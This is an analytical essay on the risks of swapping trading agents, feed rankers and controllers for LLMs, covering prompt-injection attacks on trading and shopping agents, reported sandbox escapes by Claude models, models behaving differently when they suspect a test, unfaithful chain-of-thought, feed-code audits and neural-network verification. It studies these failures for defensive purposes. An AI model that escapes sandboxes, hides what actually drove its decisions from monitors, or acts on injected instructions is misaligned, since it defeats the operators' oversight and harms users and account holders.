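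Changing a decision did not necessarily cause a loss. When Na and colleagues tampered with the input of the agent that makes the final decision, they changed 97% of decisions, but the median change was worth $0 to the simulated account, which could not sell short. They also cite real agents controlling live wallets, where manipulated inputs led one agent to transfer funds to an attacker and losses reached six figures. Those agents had permission to send money, while the simulated team could only buy, sell or hold.

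*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of trading agent on a month of replayed US share prices. An "adaptive" agent chose its own tools and steps, while a "procedural" one followed a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and order. The adaptive agent returned 7.81% for the month without news, 11.59% with real news and 5.26% with fake news.

The procedural agent returned 5.83% with fake news and spread its money more evenly. Its largest holding averaged 13% of the portfolio, compared with 41% for the adaptive agent. Yan and colleagues conclude that the fixed sequence partly absorbed the false information. That is plausible, but they don't report running the procedural agent with real news, and in their other experiments it returned about 1% when undisturbed. The backtest also left out trading costs.

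By far the largest loss in *TradeTrap* came when the experimenters falsified the procedural agent's record of its holdings so that it always appeared to own a share, even after selling it. The agent kept selling, and because the account allowed short selling, the account lost 61% of its value in a rising market. This weakness has little to do with LLMs, since a broken count also kept Knight's router trading. A team that finds this problem in a replacement should check whether the old component has it too. *TradeTrap* also includes a test labeled "prompt injection", but in that test the experimenters rewrote the agent's own instructions, so the result applies to someone with access to the system, not to an outsider who posts text.

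In 2000, long before LLMs, a false press release cost Emulex $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave that release to three recent LLMs, and all three sold their whole position. They also sold everything after a single invented headline. When 400 simulated agents behaved this way in one market, the headline caused a crash in every run, because all the sales arrived within one decision cycle. The agents had permission to make each sale. Hard limits outside the models prevented the crash.

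### A recommendation that backfired

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that 31 companies had tried to bias AI assistants' product recommendations by hiding instructions in links. *The Injection Paradox* (Paeng, 2026), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, examines how such instructions affect the products they promote.

Paeng had several LLMs rank wireless earbuds using the same 40 documents. Four of the documents were about earbuds from Edifier, a lesser-known brand. Paeng hid an instruction promoting Edifier in one of the four and counted how often Edifier's earbuds ranked in the top two. In another version, that document was also three times as long and contained exaggerated praise.

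| Model | Original documents | Hidden instruction added | Instruction, extra length and praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 40% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 12% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 8% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 8% | 0% |

The instruction helped Edifier in GPT-4o-mini, and three newer GPT models moved in the same direction. It hurt Edifier in Sonnet and Opus. With the fully altered document, Opus put Edifier in its top two in none of 50 trials. When Paeng removed that document, Edifier still reached the top two in 28% of trials, so the three unaltered documents must also have lost influence. The evidence for this wider effect is weaker in Sonnet, where Edifier reached the top two in 8% of trials both with the instruction alone and with the document removed.

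None of the Claude models refused the task. Opus and Sonnet ranked other brands higher, so a user would see no sign that anything had happened. Adding warnings and worked examples to the prompt didn't restore Edifier's ranking. Opus showed a clear drop of 34 percentage points when the target was Apple earbuds, but the 14-point drop for Samsung earbuds could be chance.

Paeng attributes the drop to safety training, in which developers teach a model to resist manipulation. The experiment can't confirm this, because it compared finished models rather than one model with and without the training, and Haiku showed no drop. The experiment does show that a model can ignore an instruction and still change its output because of it. A company could use this against a competitor by hiding a clumsy instruction in a page about the competitor's product.

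If a shop now scores each product separately, text about one product can't lower another product's score. The shop has probably never written this guarantee down, but it belongs in the inventory because it may not hold with any model that reads all the candidates together.

### When a boundary becomes a rate

If a parser accepts only three trading calls, the model behind it cannot open other people's files, and developers know this without running a test. When an agent can run code, whether it stays within the limits its operators set depends partly on its behaviour, and developers can only measure how often it exceeds them.

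Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, makes such measurements with a sandbox, a restricted environment that separates a program from the rest of a computer. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests in a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened so that a model could reach things outside it. Mythos 5.2 used outside files or credentials in 3.1% of the test scenarios, compared with 39% for an earlier model, Mythos 5. The result matters beyond the organizations with access to Mythos because the widely available Fable 5.2 is the same model with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

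A twelvefold drop is good evidence for the view that newer models stray less and that the problem will therefore shrink by itself. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports an improvement. A lower rate means fewer incidents and less work for whatever catches them, and where mistakes are easy to undo, that may be all a team needs. Older components, such as the rule-based controller in the cooling plants, also fail, but even at its worst that controller could only choose settings for the plant's equipment.

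Even a low breach rate allows breaches when an agent does a lot of work. If each of 100 tasks had an independent 3.1% chance of a breach, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.969¹⁰⁰, or about 96%. Ordinary tasks in an intact sandbox should be much safer than Anthropic's scenarios, which gave the model a way out. But a controller that acts every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year, so one breach per 10,000 decisions would still mean about ten breaches a year.

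The rate also applies only to one version of a model under one set of tests. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that, during a partner's tests, Mythos 5.1 had exploited a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. The company rated the incident as low severity. According to Pogorelec, Mythos 5.2 produces remarks that it may be in a test more often than other recent Claude models do, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model behaves better when it appears to be under test, the measured rate will be too low.

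The reply is weaker still against attackers, because they can choose the scenario, which makes an average over many scenarios a poor measure of the risk. If a model fails in 3 scenarios out of 100 and fails in those three almost every time, an attacker who finds one of them can use it repeatedly. Prompt instructions can catch an honest mistake, but they offer little protection against an attacker, whose text enters the same context. The trading platform lumibot earned only partial marks on 17 of the 18 safeguards in Wang and Saxena's options study, mostly for instructions of this kind or for settings that the operator may leave off.

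A broker that rejects unprotected calls does so whichever model or version sends them. For each action that would do serious harm, the inventory should therefore record whether the parser or the account rules it out. If only the model's behaviour prevents the action, the inventory should give the rate at which the model takes it, and that rate needs measuring again whenever the model changes.

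## Checking whether decisions can still be explained

Limits on a component's actions do not explain why it chose one permitted action over another. When a post vanishes from a feed or an order goes out at a bad price, someone will want to know why. Their ability to find out depends on whether an outsider can read the rule the component follows, whether an engineer with full access can trace a decision to its causes, and whether any reason the component writes for its decision matches the actual cause. Replacing the component may change any of these without changing the others.

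A plain TWAP algorithm follows a readable rule and its decisions can be traced, but it gives no reasons for them. An LLM that decides from a prompt can give a fluent reason for every decision, but nobody can work out what it will decide from the prompt alone. Most large systems fall somewhere between the two. The feed of X, formerly Twitter, is an unusually well-documented example because the company has published code for it since 2023. Over the same period, the company has built its own LLM, Grok, into the pipeline.

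### What an outsider can read

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes some of this a legal requirement. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess and reduce the systemic risks their recommenders create, describe the main ranking parameters in plain language, and offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling. Regulators can demand an explanation of a recommender's design and logic. Vetted researchers can request non-public data, although the law does not mention source code.

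X published its code voluntarily. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen, used it to find out how much an auditor can learn from such a release. They had little earlier work to build on. A 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits had found only one that examined source code, and it covered news apps.

The repository they audited, twitter/the-algorithm, contains about 615,000 lines of code, too many to read from beginning to end. They therefore walked backwards through it. They started with the code that assembles the finished timeline and followed each decision upstream to the components and data behind it. They set aside any code that the current product never calls. A trail ended either at something inside the repository or at a model, service or setting that X had not released, which they recorded as a dead end. They also sorted the components into four classes:

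| Class | What an auditor can read | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I, fully inspectable | The logic and its values | A filter that removes posts older than 48 hours |
| II, parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values X runs it with | A multiplier for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, 0.75 unless X overrides it |
| III, interface only | The call to a component and the signals it returns | Grok's labels for each post |
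| IV, opaque | A name | A table of "evergreen" posts that get extra routes into feeds |

Bekavac and Mayer illustrate the problem with a reply from a user with a blue checkmark, scored for a viewer who doesn't follow them. The age filter is easy to check. A model called Navi then predicts the probabilities of 15 kinds of engagement, and a weighted sum combines them. Two multipliers of 0.75, one for replies and one for accounts the viewer doesn't follow, together multiply the result by 0.5625 if X uses the defaults. An auditor can follow these steps but can't calculate the score, because Navi is not in the release and the code gives all 30 ranking weights as 0.0, since X sets the real values elsewhere.

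The audit found 13 dead ends, including both of the system's ranking models, the real weights, the switches that determine which components run, and Grok's prompts and label definitions. The release still contained parts of the 2023 system, with 36 references to settings that no longer exist. Without a check for unused code, Bekavac and Mayer would have reported these as gaps in the live system. Teams that audit their own pipelines need the same check and should delete any unused code it finds, since such code started Knight's runaway trading.

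### From a visible boost to an unknown weight

Twitter's paid checkmark shows how a rule can remain in a system but become harder to read. The first 2023 release of Twitter's code multiplied the scores of accounts with a paid checkmark by 4 for people who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, could report both numbers directly from the code.

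The 2025 code no longer has those multipliers. The checkmark is now one of the inputs to Navi, which may have learned to reward it heavily, ignore it or penalize it. Critics of the 2023 system could argue that 4 was too high, but the 2025 code has no equivalent number to dispute. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because the checkmark's design misleads users, but the decision did not address ranking. Bekavac and Mayer propose measuring the checkmark's effect on ranking by scoring matched posts with it switched on and off, which requires access to the model.

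Any neural ranker can hide a preference in this way, but using Grok adds another difficulty. In 2023 X published the training code for a classifier that detected abusive posts, including its eight labels, but withheld the weights and some inputs. The 2025 code can instead attach 13 annotations from Grok to each post, including ones for spam, "slop", low quality and political inclination. Four filters can then remove posts that Grok marked as gore, adult content, spam or violence.

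Anyone can read these filters, which only check the label. But the release doesn't define spam or slop, because Grok decides what counts as either using prompts that X hasn't disclosed. Publishing the prompts and Grok's weights would help, but Bekavac and Mayer point out that an auditor who ran the model again might get a different label for the same post. X generates each post's labels once and stores them, so the stored label is the only reliable record of what the filter acted on.

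The audit could still check one claim about Grok, a comment in the code stating that the political label does not affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found no filter or ranking step in the release that uses the label. They did find code that can record how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts each user receives. Both this code and the whole Grok layer are off by default in the release, and a reader of the code can't tell whether X has turned them on. The audit is good evidence about what X disclosed, but it can't establish what X's servers were doing.

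### What Phoenix keeps

In January 2026 X published a rewritten recommender in a separate repository, xai-org/x-algorithm. SpaceXAI lists it as the algorithm that powers the For You feed, the default timeline on X. Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse this version, so their findings should be checked before they are applied to it. The two releases are easy to confuse because both contain a ranker called Phoenix. It ranks the feed in the newer release but is an alternative, switched off by default, in the audited one.

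Phoenix is a narrow optimizer by the definitions used here, like LinkedIn's transformer. It receives a viewer's engagement history and a set of candidate posts, and returns the probability of each action on a fixed list, such as liking, replying, blocking the author or reporting the post. X (2026) calls it "Grok-based" in the notes to its May release, and it does use the transformer architecture of Grok-1, an earlier open model, but it doesn't take instructions or write text as an LLM does.

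The company also reports that it removed every hand-engineered feature, so engineers can no longer look for the cause of a prediction among inputs that a person chose and named. But X kept several parts of the old design that make decisions easier to trace. Ordinary code still removes duplicates, posts from blocked authors and posts with muted words. A weighted sum still turns the predicted probabilities into a score.

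Phoenix also scores each candidate independently. In a transformer, attention normally lets each part of the input affect how the model processes the others. Phoenix blocks attention between candidates, so a post's score depends on the viewer's history and the post itself, but not on the other posts in the batch. X says it did this for consistency and easier caching. The design also makes scores easier to explain, because an engineer can change one detail of a post, score it again and attribute any difference to that change. If an LLM reads 500 posts together, the result for one post may also depend on any of the other 499.

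### The weights X has published

The May notes gave the formula without its weights. X published the weights on August 13, 2026, and *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists the main ones. The table applies five of them to one post and one viewer, using invented probabilities.

| Action | Weight | Predicted probability | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | +0.050 |
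| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | +0.050 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.001 | +0.020 |
| Choose "not interested" | −43.2 | 0.001 | −0.043 |
| Report | −234 | 0.00005 | −0.012 |
| Total | | | +0.065 |

This is a useful partial explanation. A one-in-a-thousand chance of "not interested" lowered the post's score almost as much as a one-in-ten chance of a like raised it. As with LinkedIn's formula, this doesn't explain the predicted probabilities themselves. An engineer would have to look inside the network for that.

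Readers can also misunderstand a published rule. Soon after the release, people divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancelled 468 likes. X corrected them the next day in a comment added to the code. The weights multiply the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of past likes or reports. According to Antipov, X estimates that a report is on average less than a thousandth as likely as a like, so the report weight has to be large to have any effect.

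JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted guide to the August code, describes several adjustments that follow the sum. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and a third keeps 43.75%. Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75%. A later step rearranges roughly the top 150 posts for variety, and ad placement can move posts again. A post's final position therefore depends on the other candidates, even though its original score doesn't, so an engineer needs a record of those candidates too to explain why a post appeared ninth.

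The explanation also needs a date, because the weights behind a decision can change. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) quotes Elon Musk, X's owner, promising to publish updates every four weeks. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* tracks the weights through those updates with help from an LLM. By that account, the weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December, while the weight for a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. The penalty therefore fell from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times, even though it grew in absolute terms. An engineer who explained an August decision with December's weights would get it wrong. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted after the 2023 release that platforms change their weights often, and that people can use published weights to game the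 feed.

Mick's reading of the December code also shows how an LLM's label can affect an otherwise simple formula. If Grok's spam check labels a post as fishing for replies, the post gets no points for predicted replies. For the post in the table, this would lower the score by 0.050, to about 0.015, a drop of more than three quarters. An engineer could trace the drop to the label in seconds but would have no comparable way to find out why Grok applied the label. Mick could not confirm that the change is live because one of the switches involved isn't public.

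### How much the new release improved

Before the August release, researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) doubted that the January version of the code could help anyone understand how X works. Wiedemann, in *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, argues that the new code is less transparent than it looks. A preference once written in the code can now be hidden in a trained model, where reading the code will not reveal it.

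The August weights resolve part of this criticism, because anyone can now see which kinds of engagement the formula rewards. That was one of the main questions Bekavac and Mayer could not answer from the older repository. Wiedemann's point still holds for the probabilities. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the release, lists Phoenix's live trained weights and the content classifiers' prompts among what X has withheld. X's head of product, Keith Coleman, said in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* that people can run the ranker outside the company. But without the live weights, they can't reproduce the score a real member's post received.

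Outsiders also have no way to confirm that X runs the code it publishes. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Musk promised in July 2026 to let third parties check this. That check would be more useful than another large release of code, because every conclusion drawn from the code depends on X actually running it.

A company that replaces a ranker can learn from both repositories. Separate probabilities and a readable sum are worth keeping even if a general model supplies some of the inputs. If an LLM produces labels, the company should store each label with the post, the prompt and the model version. If an LLM orders the whole feed from a prompt, the company has no ranking weights to publish, and outsiders could learn from the prompt only what the company asked for.

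### Whether written reasons make up for the loss

An LLM can write out its reasons for ranking a post low, which neither Navi nor Phoenix can do. A written reason is faithful if it reports the factors that changed the output. People can't tell whether a reason is faithful by reading it, because an unfaithful one can be just as plausible. Researchers therefore change something in the input, see whether the output changes, and check whether the model's stated reason mentions what they changed.

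In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful explanations were longer on average than the faithful ones, so a detailed explanation is no more likely to be true.

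In a second experiment in the same study, the researchers trained models in settings that rewarded them for following hints to wrong answers. The models learned to follow the hints in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. This experiment is closer to what happens in a pipeline, where a team that fine-tunes an LLM to win clicks also rewards an outcome without rewarding an honest account of how the model reached it.

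Other results look much better. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without planting hints. They asked pairs of questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, and looked for pairs where a model consistently gave the same answer to both and justified it each time. This happened in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length before answering.

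Claude 3.7 Sonnet did very well on one test and badly on the other, but the tests measure different things. Arcuschin and colleagues counted how often one kind of false justification appears in answers to ordinary questions, while Chen and colleagues started from cases where a hint had changed the answer. The second result is more worrying for a ranker because feeds contain many possible hints, such as checkmarks, like counts and famous names.

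*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) found that a model's written reasoning is more revealing when the model can't do the task without it. A model that has to work through a long calculation in writing will find it hard to omit the important steps. Deciding whether one short post is spam probably doesn't require written reasoning, so the reason a model gives may have little to do with its decision. Even a model that accurately reports what it considered may not act sensibly, and some trading agents have stated a risk and then ignored it.

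All these models are now old, and the percentages may be quite different for current ones. But a team can run the same kind of test on its own replacement. It could take a few hundred posts, make a copy of each that differs only in the checkmark, and have the LLM rank both versions several times, because its output varies. If the checkmark regularly moves posts up and the written reasons rarely mention it, the team shouldn't use those reasons to answer complaints or satisfy a regulator. The comparison would also show how much the checkmark affects the ranking, whatever reasons the model gives. Alternatively, the team could have the model write a readable program that makes the decisions, so that people can inspect the rule.

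### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers look for the causes of a model's decisions in the network itself, without relying on what the model writes. Two recent papers suggest this may be easier than the standard view long held. That view was that it would be hard because individual neurons mix unrelated concepts. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, October 2026) argues that most neurons are understandable on their own. It estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if you count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026) separately found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

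If these findings hold for other models, engineers will have a much better list of a model's parts, but they will still have to work out how those parts produced a particular decision. To find out why Grok labelled a post as spam, an engineer would have to identify the neurons that mattered for that post, trace their effects through the later layers, and confirm the explanation by changing those neurons and checking that the label changes. The 10% of neurons without one main function could make this harder. If a decision depended on 20 neurons picked at random, the chance that all of them had one main function would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

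Rankers like Phoenix may be even harder to interpret than LLMs, because they learn partly or entirely from records of behaviour rather than language. A neuron in a ranker may respond to a pattern of clicks that has no name, whereas one in an LLM may respond to something a person can recognize, such as insults or French. For now, changing one input at a time and measuring the effect is a more practical way to explain a single ranking decision, and it works on both the old component and its replacement.

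## Checking whether safe behaviour can still be proved

If its assumptions hold, a proof covers all of a component's decisions in advance, while an explanation accounts for one decision afterwards. Feed rankers rarely had such proofs to lose, but control systems often do, because the physical process follows known equations and the old controller is a short formula.

### A stability proof for a heater

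Let x be the number of degrees by which a room is warmer than its set temperature, so that x is negative when the room is too cold. Let u be the heater's power above or below the level that holds the room at the set temperature, in units that each change the temperature by 0.1 degrees per step. Left alone, the room loses a tenth of its deviation in each step. Together,

x(next) = 0.9x + 0.1u

The controller turns the heater down in proportion to the deviation, u = −Kx, which is the first term of the PID formula on its own. Putting this into the first equation gives

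x(next) = 0.9x − 0.1Kx = (0.9 − 0.1K)x

Each step multiplies the deviation by the same number. The deviation shrinks if that number is between −1 and 1, which requires K to be between −1 and 19. With K = 4 the number is 0.5, so a deviation of 8 degrees becomes 4, then 2, then 1. With K = 20 the number is −1.1, so the room alternates between too warm and too cold, and the deviation grows a little each time.

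The result holds for every starting temperature, although nobody has run a test. For more complicated systems, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the target that falls at every step. Here x² works, because with K = 4 each step reduces it to a quarter of its previous value.

The proof assumes that 0.9 and 0.1 describe the room, that the sensor is accurate, that the heater can supply whatever power the formula gives, and that nothing else heats or cools the room. Engineers can relax some of these assumptions. If the true values lie anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95 and from 0.08 to 0.12, K = 4 gives a multiplier between 0.37 and 0.63, and the deviation still shrinks. If sunshine and open doors shift the temperature by up to 0.3 degrees per step, the deviation settles to within 0.6 degrees.

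The proof also assumes that the controller acts on fresh readings, which is easy to forget. If every reading is one step old, the upper limit on K falls from 19 to 10, so a controller with K = 15 that is stable with fresh readings becomes unstable.

Unlike this controller, model predictive control, which is common in chemical plants, accounts for limits such as a maximum temperature. At each step, it uses equations like the one above to predict, say, the next 20 steps, and searches for the best sequence of actions that keeps every prediction within the limits. It then carries out the first action, takes new readings and plans again.

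An action that is permitted now can leave no permitted action later. For example, a car can obey the speed limit until it is too close to a wall to stop. To rule this out, engineers require every plan to end in a state from which a simple backup rule could keep the system within its limits indefinitely. After the system takes the first action, the rest of the plan followed by one action from the backup rule is also a permitted plan. The same argument applies at every later step, so a permitted plan always exists. The learned controller in the cooling plants had no such guarantee, and its limits sometimes left it with no permitted action.

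### What changes when a language model chooses u

The first equation describes the room, so it still holds after the replacement. The proof fails at the next line, where −Kx is substituted for u, because the engineer has no usable formula for the LLM's output. The model's weights do define a calculation, but it has billions of terms, and a provider that offers the model over the internet usually doesn't release the weights.

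The value of x alone no longer determines the controller's output u, because the model samples its output and because that output also depends on the prompt's wording and any history it contains. The provider may also change the model, and a result about the old version would then no longer apply.

A much weaker result can still be proved. If the heater can only keep u between −10 and 10, a room that starts within 10 degrees of its set temperature stays within 10 degrees whatever the LLM chooses, because 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 10. The old proof showed that the deviation falls to zero. Even the weaker result depends on the deviation shrinking by itself. In a process where the deviation grows by itself, with 1.1 in place of 0.9, the heater's limits would give no such guarantee. However, engineers can often prove more about a filter placed around the model.

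Restricting the input can make the stronger proof possible again. Suppose the prompt is a fixed sentence containing one number, the deviation, which ranges from −10.0 to 10.0 and is given to one decimal place. There are then 201 possible prompts. Suppose also that the team runs a fixed version of the model on its own computers, always takes the most likely token, and has checked that the computation is repeatable. An engineer can run all 201 prompts and check that each answer shrinks the deviation, which proves the property for that version, to within the sensor's rounding. But a table of the 201 answers would do the same job without the LLM. If the prompt includes the last ten readings, the number of possible prompts rises to 201¹⁰, or about 10²³, and adding a free-text maintenance note raises it far beyond that.

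*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) states that, in general, a verifier that sees only a model's outputs may need to try every token sequence up to some length to prove that a property holds for all of them. The task becomes manageable only if the permitted inputs can be described by a rule that lets the verifier treat many of them together. The paper also proposes approximating a transformer by a weighted automaton, a simpler machine that mathematicians know how to check. The construction starts from a single-layer transformer, and a proof about the automaton would apply to the transformer only as far as the two agree.

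### A missing specification is a separate problem

Size is one obstacle to proofs about LLMs, and the one people often blame. Another is that many of the properties people care about have no precise definition, which is also a problem for small networks.

| | Property with a formula | Property without one |
|---|---|---|
| Small network | Never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course | Never pass a toxic post |
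| LLM | Halve the temperature deviation at every step | Never favour posts that start quarrels |

Researchers have proved properties like the one at the top left of the table. Better verification software might one day help prove the one below it, but the software won't help with the right-hand column until someone defines "toxic" or "quarrel" in terms of the network's inputs. A team that can't write such a definition would do better to plan its tests than to keep looking for a proof.

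### How far neural-network verification has come

Many of the networks that researchers verify are built from units called ReLUs, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive (the unit is "on") and zero otherwise ("off"). If you know which units are on, the whole network reduces to a linear formula like the heater's. Verification is hard because n units have 2ⁿ on-off combinations.

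*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examines 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers describing the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and chooses between "clear of conflict" and several turns. Each has 300 ReLUs, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of on and off states. The Reluplex program leaves each unit's state open for as long as it can, and splits the problem into two cases only when it cannot make progress otherwise. It proved, among other properties, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never when the intruder is close and on a collision course. Earlier specialized tools had handled about 10 to 20 units in a single layer. The paper also shows that verifying such properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

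Many current tools pass a whole range of inputs through the network layer by layer and compute bounds that are certain to contain every output but may be too wide. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes their sum and their difference, and the next adds those two results. The output is always 2x₁, so it lies between −2 and 2. A tool that tracks only ranges calculates that the sum and the difference each lie between −2 and 2, and adding those ranges gives an output between −4 and 4. The tool therefore can't confirm that the output stays below 3, although it does.

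Such a tool is sound, because it never verifies a false property, but incomplete, because it sometimes gives no answer. A complete tool splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again until it has an answer or runs out of time. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), verifiers usually give up completeness to handle large networks. Verifiers also run out of memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of one layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs take about 4 GB, before the tool stores any bounds.

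The annual competition VNN-COMP shows the state of the art. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams worked on 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven teams and 30 sets, which still include the ACAS Xu problems. Some of those originally took days or never finished, and the tools now get about two minutes for each. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 by proof and the rest by counterexample. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, came second.

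A selection from the 2026 competition shows that the networks still have few parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) compared with LLMs.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 4 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 |

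An LLM with 8 billion parameters is about 58 times the size of VGG-16, but this ratio understates the difficulty because some of the VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are a better comparison because they share the LLM's architecture, and the LLM is more than 100,000 times their size. Their designers cut the number of layers to two or three to make verification possible, and the problems allow each pixel's brightness to change by at most 1/255.

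The results are more encouraging for replacing a PID controller with a small neural network. Learning a component from data doesn't by itself rule out a proof. The quadrotor problems use the same type of proof as the heater, in which a Lyapunov function has to fall at each step. A second small network models the quadrotor's motion, and the proof assumes this model is accurate, just as the heater's proof assumed the values 0.9 and 0.1 for the room. Another set of problems covers nine control tasks with two to six state variables and requires safety across the whole permitted range of states.

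Verifiers have bugs too. Ladner and colleagues count 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, the tool in fourth place, and one from the winner. The rules don't yet require tools to output proofs that another program can check, although the organizers name this as a long-term goal. For now, a team that relies on a "verified" result is also relying on the verifier's code, and would benefit from running a second tool.

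So far, proofs about language models cover only parts of them. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes guaranteed bounds for attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, an old LLM with 124 million parameters, and only for inputs close to chosen examples. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies how a model of GPT-2's size closes quotation marks. The proof covers a declared set of prompts, and the researchers found a counterexample outside that set. The proof also applies to a mechanism they constructed rather than the one GPT-2 learned.

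### What the guardrail certificates cover

Teams often place a guardrail classifier next to an LLM to screen text for harmful content. A proof that the classifier catches all such content would be valuable, but it would require a formal definition of "harmful", which doesn't exist. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, May 2026) presents a partial way around this problem.

In a classifier of this kind, a transformer turns the prompt into a long list of numbers, and a final step computes a weighted sum of that list and converts it into a score between 0 and 1. The classifier flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold. Kezins and colleagues fed 10,000 known toxic prompts into the transformer, treated each resulting list as a point in space, and drew a box around the points. They used the box as the definition of "toxic" and asked whether the final step flags every point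 in it.

This question has an exact answer, because the lowest weighted sum occurs at a corner of the box. Suppose there are two numbers, with weights 2 and −1. The box runs from 1 to 3 for the first and from 0 to 1 for the second. The lowest sum is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1, which converts to a score of 0.73. If the threshold is 0.5, the classifier flags the whole box. If the first number could fall to 0, the lowest sum would be −1 and the score 0.27, so the classifier would not flag part of the box.

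Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. All three failed, both with one large box and with several smaller ones, although the Llama classifier had labelled 98.5% of 200 test prompts correctly. The researchers describe the failures as proof of safety holes. The failures are less surprising than that suggests, because some of the toxic prompts used to build the boxes had scores as low as 0.002, and a box that contains a misclassified point can't pass. An ordinary test would also have found those prompts.

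The researchers also fitted bell-shaped probability distributions to the points and calculated how much of each distribution the classifier would flag. At their best thresholds, the GPT-2 classifier would flag 90%, the Llama classifier 80% and the BERT classifier 55%. Lowering BERT's threshold raised its figure to 100%, but more than a third of the test prompts it then flagged were harmless. These percentages describe the fitted distributions, which may differ from the toxic prompts that real users write.

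Even if a box passed, the proof would cover only the final step, the classifier. It would guarantee that the classifier flags any prompt whose numbers fall inside the box, but not that a new toxic prompt's numbers will fall there. For Llama, the single box contained only 23% of the toxic prompts that the researchers had held back. One set of problems in VNN-COMP has the same limitation. It uses boxes built from paraphrases of a sentence to check a network of about 4,000 parameters, but the proof doesn't cover the language model that turns the sentences into numbers.

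### A language model and a PID controller on the same heaters

*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) reports one of the few direct comparisons between an LLM and a PID controller. The controller had to keep two small laboratory heaters at a set average temperature while a fan constantly cooled one of them. Every cycle, the LLM received the temperatures, the physical constants and the permitted power range, and proposed a power for each heater. Other LLM agents checked whether the proposal would bring the average closer to the target and whether the powers were in range, and sent it back for revision if it failed either check. After a fixed number of attempts, the system applied the best proposal it had.

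The researchers also built a simulation of the heaters, which paused while the LLM was thinking. The table gives the average error in degrees.

| Controller | Real heaters | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | Not reported | 0.82 |
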